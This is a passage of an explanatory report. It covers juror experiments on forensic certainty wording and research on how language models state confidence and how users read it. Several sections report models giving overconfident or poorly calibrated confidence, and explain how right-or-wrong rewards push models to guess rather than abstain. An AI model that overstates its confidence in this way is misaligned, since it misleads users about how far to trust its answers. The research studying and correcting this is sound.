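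Two of the results suggest that people did not fully understand the accuracy figures. An error rate of 1% reduces a ratio of 5.5 million to about 99, yet people who were told the error rate were no more cautious than those who saw only the ratio. People who read only that examiners were 63% accurate gave an average estimate of 63%. Many may have just repeated the number, which is right only if the odds were even before the comparison. The prosecutor's fallacy rests on the same assumption, so a chatbot that reported "answers like this are right 90% of the time" could still mislead a user with an unusually low risk of the disease in question.

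An examiner's own test score is more relevant to a case than the profession's average, because some examiners make far more errors than others. *The Impact of Proficiency Testing Information and Error Aversions* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2019) found that a nationally representative sample of American adults assumed an examiner was proficient unless told otherwise. In *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence*, Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020) gave mock trial transcripts to groups of 1,398 and 1,420 people. They concluded that scores from blind tests, which examiners take without knowing they are being tested, can inform jurors' decisions, and that a defence lawyer can make them more noticeable.

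### Cross-examination, opposing experts and instructions

In most of the experiments, cross-examination did not expose the weaknesses of doubtful expert evidence, although judges often admit such evidence on the theory that it will. Kadane and Koehler found that it had no impact on fingerprint evidence, whichever conclusion the examiner gave. In Garrett, Scurich and Crozier's second firearms experiment, with 1,260 people, cross-examination did not consistently lead participants to discount the examiner's conclusion. In the 2009 hair experiment, neither cross-examination nor a judge's instruction about the limits of the method changed people's estimates. In Koehler's shoe print study, an expert who volunteered the risk of error was less persuasive, but the same risk had no effect when a lawyer brought it out.

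Garrett and Mitchell's second experiment is an exception, because the examiner's admission that his identification could be wrong lowered ratings at least as much under cross-examination as when he volunteered it. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that the effect depends on whether the answer contradicts what jurors already believed or what the expert said earlier. A lawyer who only gets an expert to agree that the method is subjective may not change jurors' belief in the conclusion.

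An opposing expert seems to work better. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) showed 1,716 people eligible for jury service a case with one of three kinds of defence expert. One explained the general risk of error in fingerprint comparison, another said this print was unsuitable for comparison, and a third had compared it and excluded the defendant as its source. All three changed how people saw the prosecution's evidence, but the two who gave new opinions about the print itself were the most effective. According to Pompedda and colleagues, a later firearms experiment by Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, also found fewer guilty verdicts when a defence expert challenged the examiner's conclusion and explained the limits of the method. Defendants in the trials that Garrett and Neufeld reviewed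 rarely had a defence expert.

The evidence on judges' instructions is more limited. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier suggest that courts may need more forceful instructions, but they did not test any.

Pompedda and colleagues repeated the 2020 firearms experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the jurors, collecting 5,600 responses. The model voted to convict in only 9.4% of them. Unlike people, it gave lower estimates of guilt after cross-examination, and it became even more cautious about a match when its instructions included PCAST's report. The researchers see this caution as an advantage over human jurors, but an invented case has no known right verdict, so a lower conviction rate isn't necessarily better. They used a version from August 2024, and current models may respond differently.

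### What the rewording achieved

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read a short written case alone, often online for a small payment. In a summary of a few hundred words, the expert's conclusion may be almost the whole case against the defendant. A real jury also sees how the expert behaves, hears lawyers argue about the wording and discusses the case for hours. One juror who noticed the difference between "consistent with" and "identified" could explain it to the others, or the group could settle on the simpler reading. Martin and Moore describe one of the few studies that included deliberation. It covered bite marks and fingerprints, and the researcher, Schweitzer, suspected that jurors' existing attitudes towards each method had affected the results. Nobody knows whether the same holds for other kinds of evidence.

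Even so, in several experiments on different kinds of evidence, replacing one certainty phrase with another barely changed verdicts. The ban on "reasonable scientific certainty" removed a phrase that reformers considered meaningless, and courts had good reason to stop experts from making claims they could not support. Truthful testimony on the record also helps appeal judges and lawyers negotiating a plea. But there is little sign that the ban, or the switch to "consistent with", protects defendants from jurors who give the evidence too much weight.

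The changes that did have an effect gave people a reason to doubt the expert's conclusion, such as an admission of error, a poor test record or a second expert who disagreed. None reliably led people to weigh the evidence correctly, and a vague admission could make them discard good evidence. An AI developer who replaces "This is shingles" with "This is consistent with shingles" should therefore not expect users to become more careful. Telling users how often the system mistakes other rashes for shingles is more promising, provided the developer has measured that rate and tests how users interpret it.

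## Measurements of how AI systems state their confidence

A developer can measure how often an AI system mistakes other rashes for shingles, but a user also wants to know how far to trust a particular answer. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that how confident an answer sounds is a good guide for some models and questions and nearly worthless for others.

### Where to find a system's confidence

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then picking one. If a question offers options A to D, the probability the model gives to "B" is a measure of its confidence in B. Reading these probabilities takes little computation, but Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial developers usually hide them. A substitute that takes more computation is to ask the same question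 several times and see how often the answers agree.

The model can also state a number, such as "90% confident". It writes this number like any other text, rather than looking up its internal probabilities. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), it has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

Few users ask a model to state its confidence as a number, so they mostly see it in the model's wording. "This is shingles" expresses more confidence than "this is probably shingles", and "I don't know" expresses none.

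### How researchers score calibration

Suppose a system answers 100 medical questions and attaches one of two numbers to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = (60/100 × 0.20) + (40/100 × 0.10) = 0.16

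The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. This system scores 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time.

A third score, AUROC, depends only on the order of the stated confidences. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Here the score is about 0.60.

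A developer could fix the calibration by replacing "90%" with "70%" and "60%" with "50%". The ECE would fall to 0, but the AUROC would still be 0.60, because the system would be no better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The system could even say "62%" every time and have an ECE of 0, because 62% of its answers are correct overall.

### Stated confidence in 2026 models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested leading models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. The models had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. Most of them also took an easier quiz on reading charts. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with Anthropic's Fable 5.

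| Model | Test | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | Documents | 91.8% | 89.4% |

GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts only because the questions happened to be easy enough for its accuracy to match the confidence score it usually gives. On the documents, all 123 of its scores were 90 or above, so readers could hardly use them to spot the wrong answers. Fable 5's scores were more useful because its answers were right 95% of the time when it scored them 90 or above and 65% of the time when it scored them in the 80s.

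The other models were Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2. When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence score of 80 or more. But the grading program had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". After a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%. The models were clearly overconfident, but the test was too small to show exactly how much.

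The gap was much larger when a model had to predict its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the other 87 implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved nine.

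| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, far worse than if the model had forecast 10% for every problem. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it solved. It solved 24% of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, and 7% of the rest. A mathematician could use the forecasts to choose which problem to try first, but not to judge whether it was worth trying.

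The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself, and anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will pick too many that are harder than they look. A chatbot doesn't choose which questions patients ask it.

### Confidence as commitment to an answer

A high confidence rating may also reflect something other than the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and either committed to it by showing it to an imaginary user or withdrew it and said "I don't know". Four of the models answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), and four reasoned before answering (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode).

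The models' confidence ratings were better at predicting whether the models would commit to an answer than whether the answer was right. The AUROC for commitment was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format. The models' internal probabilities predicted both about equally well.

This gap alone doesn't prove much, because if a model withdraws every answer it rated below 60, the ratings predict withdrawal perfectly even if they are only rough estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the internal probabilities could account for. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, the network's activity just after it answered, before anyone asked it to choose whether to withdraw the answer,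 predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

The case is weaker for models that reason before answering, because much of their uncertainty arises during the reasoning and the internal probability of the final answer doesn't reflect it. In four of seven comparisons, these models' ratings predicted correctness better than their internal probabilities did. Models of both kinds also withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, so the ratings have some value. But a user who reads "95% confident" may mainly be learning that the system will keep its answer.

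### Words, abstentions and numbers

A model can express more certainty when it states its confidence as a number than when it uses words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on short puzzles about hidden objects. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it isn't in the black one. The model is asked whether the stamp is in the yellow case and should express uncertainty, because it could also be in the white one. On 300 puzzles of this kind, the model wrongly expressed certainty much more often in numbers than in words.

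| How the model could express uncertainty | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| Words ("is" or "might be") | 14% |
| Abstention ("I don't know") | 27% |
| A score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain) | 80% |

The wording of the question may partly explain the 80%. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to the yes/no question, and a 5 could mean the model was sure that nobody could know the answer. Still, the researchers found a plausible cause of overconfidence inside the network. Certainty seems to be the default, and a small group of internal features has to override it. When they strengthened 20 of these features, the model corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain verbal answers and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only one of 241 wrong scores. They tested only one model, with its reasoning switched off, and larger models or ones that reason may do better.

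Stating confidence in numbers isn't always worse than stating it in words. Tao and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions, leaving out those it declined to answer.

| How they read the model's confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary wording | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
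| Its wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| A stated number | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The number was better calibrated than the wording on SimpleQA, which has the hardest questions, but worse on the other two sets. Telling the model to hedge helped on all three. Repeated answers gave the best results, but a chatbot's user sees only one answer unless the developer builds the repetition into the product.

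### What AI systems mean by "likely"

Words such as "likely" are useful only if the reader and the system attach roughly the same probability to them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small ones such as Llama 3 8B. The researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

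The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", a word whose meaning people have never agreed on, which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85, while the models' add up to about 96. If a chatbot chooses its words by the models' scale, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will think they are a little rarer than the chatbot's estimate.

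Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model translated between numbers and expressions consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching expression, and in a separate query asked what number that expression stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would have given an average difference of 25.

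Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, reached a much less reassuring result. They had models answer questions while using such phrases, then fitted a value to each phrase according to how often the answers containing it were right. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

| Phrase | People's value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
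|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "Very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "Likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Petridis and colleagues asked models to define the words, while Duan and colleagues looked at what happened when models used them. A weather forecaster can know that "almost certain" means about 95% and still use it for forecasts of rain that prove right only 68% of the time.

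The lowest values in the table are not reliable. A value of 0.00 for "likely" would mean that such answers were never right, and three phrases, including "very likely", got exactly the same value of 0.355. This suggests that GPT-4o used these phrases too rarely for a good estimate. The models were also older than most of the 19 in the other study. But the method is the right one for a developer who wants to know how often its own system is right when it says "almost certain", provided the test includes enough uses of each phrase.

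### How training produces overconfidence

Chatbot developers train their models partly on people's ratings of answers. A rater who can't check an answer may prefer a confident one to a hedged one, and the training then reinforces the confident style. Length can also influence raters. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, whether or not it was right.

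Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, often giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then earns the same reward as a mistake, so a model can only gain by guessing. Whether guessing looks better than abstaining depends on the scoring rule, as it does when forensic examiners can answer "inconclusive". Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. The newer model would therefore rank higher on a count of right answers, but it scored slightly lower on Anthropic's measure of net accuracy.

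The same reward distorts a model's probabilities. Suppose that in questions of a certain type, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that always picks A earns 0.7 on average, while one that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% earns 0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts for this reason that the reward will make models overconfident. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites two papers as evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

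### Rewards for honest confidence

The remedy is to make unjustified confidence expensive. *SanSi* (2026) describes a method for a model that chooses among fixed options.

1. The model gives each option a probability, say 90% to A and 10% to B.
2. It draws one option at random according to those probabilities.
3. It earns 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option.
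4. Training raises the probability of options that earn more than average and lowers the others.

If A is right 70% of the time, it earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore moves probability from A to B. It stops at 70% and 30%, where both earn 0 and the model's probabilities are correct.

In three training runs, this method gave ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary training on the known right answers. Accuracy was about 72% with either method. The improvement in calibration is modest, over a method that was already fairly well calibrated, and it doesn't show how much the reward would help a chatbot trained on 1s and 0s.

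For a language model that writes its confidence as a number, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a similar reward from Damani and colleagues at MIT. If q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.40 when it outputs a confidence of 100% and 0.49 when it outputs 70%, which is the confidence that gives the highest average reward. When the model's confidence matches its accuracy, its average reward is the square of that accuracy, so the reward is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

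A logarithmic penalty also rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly, but it has no upper limit. With that penalty, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer would score about −0.19 on average if it gave that answer and stated 50% confidence. It would score 0 if it instead gave an answer it knew was wrong and stated 0% confidence. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer would score 0.25 on average.

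Developers are still trying variations, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that two recent reward functions don't guarantee that a model gets the highest reward by reporting its confidence honestly. All these methods need questions with known answers, which are easier to find in mathematics than in legal advice. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that models' self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, so developers would have to retest it on the kinds that users ask.

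### Separating the evidence from the prior

Even an honest "80%" mixes evidence with prior odds. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, found a way to keep the two apart when a model judges whether a statement is true. They measure how probable the model finds the statement after a prompt describing factual statements, and again after a prompt describing false ones:

evidence = log P(statement | "factual" prompt) − log P(statement | "false" prompt)

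This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a developer can combine it with whatever prior odds suit the case. A rare word makes the statement less probable after both prompts, so its effect largely cancels out, as an irrelevant coin toss does in a forensic likelihood ratio.

The researchers tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Its average ECE was 0.115, the lowest of the ten methods they compared. Asking the model directly whether each statement was true, and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", gave an ECE of 0.206. Direct questioning ranked true statements above false ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.694 against 0.689 for the first method.

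Calibration alone would give a misleading picture of the results by language. The new method was better calibrated in Hindi (ECE 0.060) than in English (0.158), but in Hindi it could barely tell true statements from false ones (AUROC 0.581, against 0.778 in English). Its Hindi probabilities were well calibrated largely because they showed little confidence either way.

Another limitation is that the method measures how strongly the model's training supports a sentence, when a patient needs to know how strongly a raised liver enzyme supports a diagnosis of liver disease. The result also only approximates a likelihood ratio, because the researchers adjust for the length of each statement.

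### Reports that share a source

A system that reports the strength of evidence also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If three websites say that a medicine causes rashes, they may be describing three separate studies or repeating one press release. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with 2,976 puzzles that have exact answers. Each puzzle has an unknown fact, a stated prior and two sources that make three reports each. Every report is right 65% of the time, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9. Three independent reports that agree have a ratio of about 6.4, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 86%. Three copies of one report still have a ratio of about 1.9, which raises it only to 65%.

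The researchers varied how closely the reports from one source depended on each other, and told the models exactly how. The table shows the weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as the equivalent number of independent reports.

| | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
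| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol were almost exactly right. Haiku overcounted the reports, giving the three a weight of 2.9 even when they were perfect copies. Luna stayed too close to the prior, much as mock jurors do when they hear a likelihood ratio. Reasoning was switched off for Haiku and Luna but not for Opus and Sol, which may explain part of the difference.

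An instruction to count each source only once made the best models, Opus and Sol, less accurate when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles and so discarded good evidence. Their answers went from almost exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. Luna improved slightly with independent reports, although it followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 puzzles. Developers therefore can't assume that a rule against double counting will improve a particular model's answers unless they test it on that model.

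The best models can evidently combine a prior with evidence correctly when given all the numbers. A chatbot that reads three web pages about a medicine has to work out whether they rely on the same trial and how reliable each page is, and these puzzles didn't test either skill.

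## Experiments on people who read AI answers

The wording of an answer can mislead people about how reliable it is, even when the AI system is well calibrated. In the jury experiments, researchers had to compare people's beliefs with a formula, because an invented trial has no true verdict. Experiments on AI answers can use questions with known answers, so researchers can check directly whether people believe the right answers more than the wrong ones.

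### What a model knows and what its readers think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each of 40 answers was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, but didn't show it to participants.

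The table compares AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but the explanations gave participants very little of that information.

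Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right, with a calibration error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. The choice of questions probably contributed. The researchers picked questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, so someone used to a more accurate chatbot would guess too high. But the choice of questions can't explain the participants' low AUROC, since the models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers on the same questions.

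In a second experiment, with 179 people, the answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants were more confident when the opening expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes, as their AUROC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with none.

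Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence, for example "I am not sure" when the confidence was low. In this subset, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose hedges consistently tracked its confidence. People who used such a system might learn to take the hedges more seriously.

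Participants' doubts became better founded, but their answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer might be wrong but didn't know enough to choose a better one. A patient who doubts a model's answer could ask a doctor, but participants didn't have that option.

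A model can also display its confidence as a number, but this can make readers overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions and rated their confidence before and after seeing an AI system's answer.

| What people saw | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
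| The AI's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Both groups improved by a similar amount, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 4 points to 9 in the first group and from 6 to 15 in the second. The models' stated confidence is often too high, and people seem to have adopted some of it.

### Hedging in the first person

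An early experiment on hedging had more encouraging results. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects.

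The gain in accuracy matters more than the loss of trust, because a warning that only made people distrust everything would also lead them to reject good advice. The result doesn't show that a chatbot should hedge every answer, because a phrase that appears on right and wrong answers alike doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Readers also interpret hedges differently depending on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. In one experiment it cites, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. So a chatbot that uses the word consistently could still alarm people about serious diseases.

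### Confident answers in several languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first measured how often confident answers were wrong. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and told the models to include a phrase expressing how certain they were. When GPT-4o expressed near-absolute certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong about half the time when it expressed that level of certainty.

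Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who did the same task in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The researchers multiplied the share who relied on confident replies by GPT-4o's error rate to estimate the risk of relying on a confident mistake.

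| Language | Relied on confident wording | GPT-4o wrong when confident | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers. They were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese and so doesn't signal much doubt. A developer who translates a tested English warning can't assume it will have the same effect.

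"Overrely" may be too strong a word for some of these results. If GPT-4o's confident answers are right about 85% of the time, relying on two-thirds of them to avoid looking up a capital city isn't reckless. The same reliance on Llama 3.1 8B would be, but participants couldn't tell which model they were using. The experiment also didn't measure accuracy. The estimated risk assumes that people would rely on right and wrong answers equally often, but they might have rejected some of the wrong ones if they had seen them.

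Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely on a plain reply, such as "The answer is...", even more than on a reply that claims certainty. Chatbots seldom state their certainty unless a user or developer asks them to, so the plain reply is the one most people see.

### Marking words and reasoning steps

A single hedge or percentage for a whole answer doesn't show when one part is much less certain than the rest. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed replies from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could follow links in the reply or search Google before choosing between two answers.

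A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw a score for the whole reply. The third group saw a diagram that split the reply into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth group saw red shading on the words the model had given a low probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
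|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole reply | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking single words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether its reply was right or wrong. Readers may have taken the unmarked words as reliable. But a word's probability mostly reflects how predictable it is. A model can give a low probability to a correct word because several synonyms would also fit, and a high probability to a false statement that is common in its training data.

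The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking without raising agreement. Clicks on links fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the reply's reliability without going elsewhere. If so, it didn't make them more accurate. The model that wrote the reply also produced the arguments and their scores, so studying them is no substitute for checking an independent source.

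None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. The model's uncertainty scores were often too low for wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept them that way to reflect current methods. Better scores might have improved accuracy. The rise in agreement is modest for a study that compared three displays on many measures, and the finding needs to be replicated.

This is a randomised experiment on medical information for the public, but it differs considerably from a consultation. Participants answered set questions about other people's health and did not have to describe symptoms or decide whether to see a doctor. They outperformed the AI, which was right only half the time. Without an uncertainty display, they accepted 83% of its right replies and 52% of its wrong ones. The people who read GPT-3.5's answers did not outperform that model, but they had more options to choose from.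 In the medical experiment, rejecting a wrong reply left only the right one, and being able to search the web probably helped too.

### Confidence labels and sources

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with simpler displays. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking the blood pressure drug labetalol. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources, a combination of sources and hedged or confident wording, or nothing. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

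On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. One of the wrong answers recommended starting labetalol at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The displayed confidence made a similarly small difference, with average ratings of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. In the percentage version, "high" was 85% and "low" was 30%. If those figures were calibrated, answers marked 85% would be right almost six times as often as wrong, and answers marked 30% would be wrong more than twice as often as right. People who saw percentages responded no more strongly to the confidence level than those who saw words.

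Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected trust. Trust rose by about half a point after a right answer and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one, with a larger drop if the chatbot had displayed high confidence. This gives developers a commercial reason not to overstate confidence, but only if users find out about the mistakes. Someone who follows bad advice and recovers anyway may never learn that it was wrong.

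One reason for the weak response may be that people don't agree on what "confidence" means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Some switched between meanings during the interview. The phrase "85% confident" doesn't specify what the 85% is a percentage of. A likelihood ratio rules out some of these readings because the expert who gives it has to name two hypotheses.

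The same team surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or read the sources.

### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations made people overconfident in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but they can help with other kinds of questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of AI help on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both comparisons, the AI was right on six out of ten questions, and 20 people received each version of the help.

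On the visual puzzles, people who worked alone got 25% right, and those with AI help got between 54% and 61%. Adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's prediction made no significant difference. On the logic questions, the results depended heavily on the format.

| Help with logic questions | Right overall | Accepted right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
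| With probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a careful reader can find a mistake in the explanation. Someone who reads that a raised liver enzyme suggests fatty liver disease can't check the claim from the explanation alone. This may be why explanations worked here and not in the experiments on general knowledge. Even in the best group, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

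A smaller study in the same paper measured the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not.

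### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

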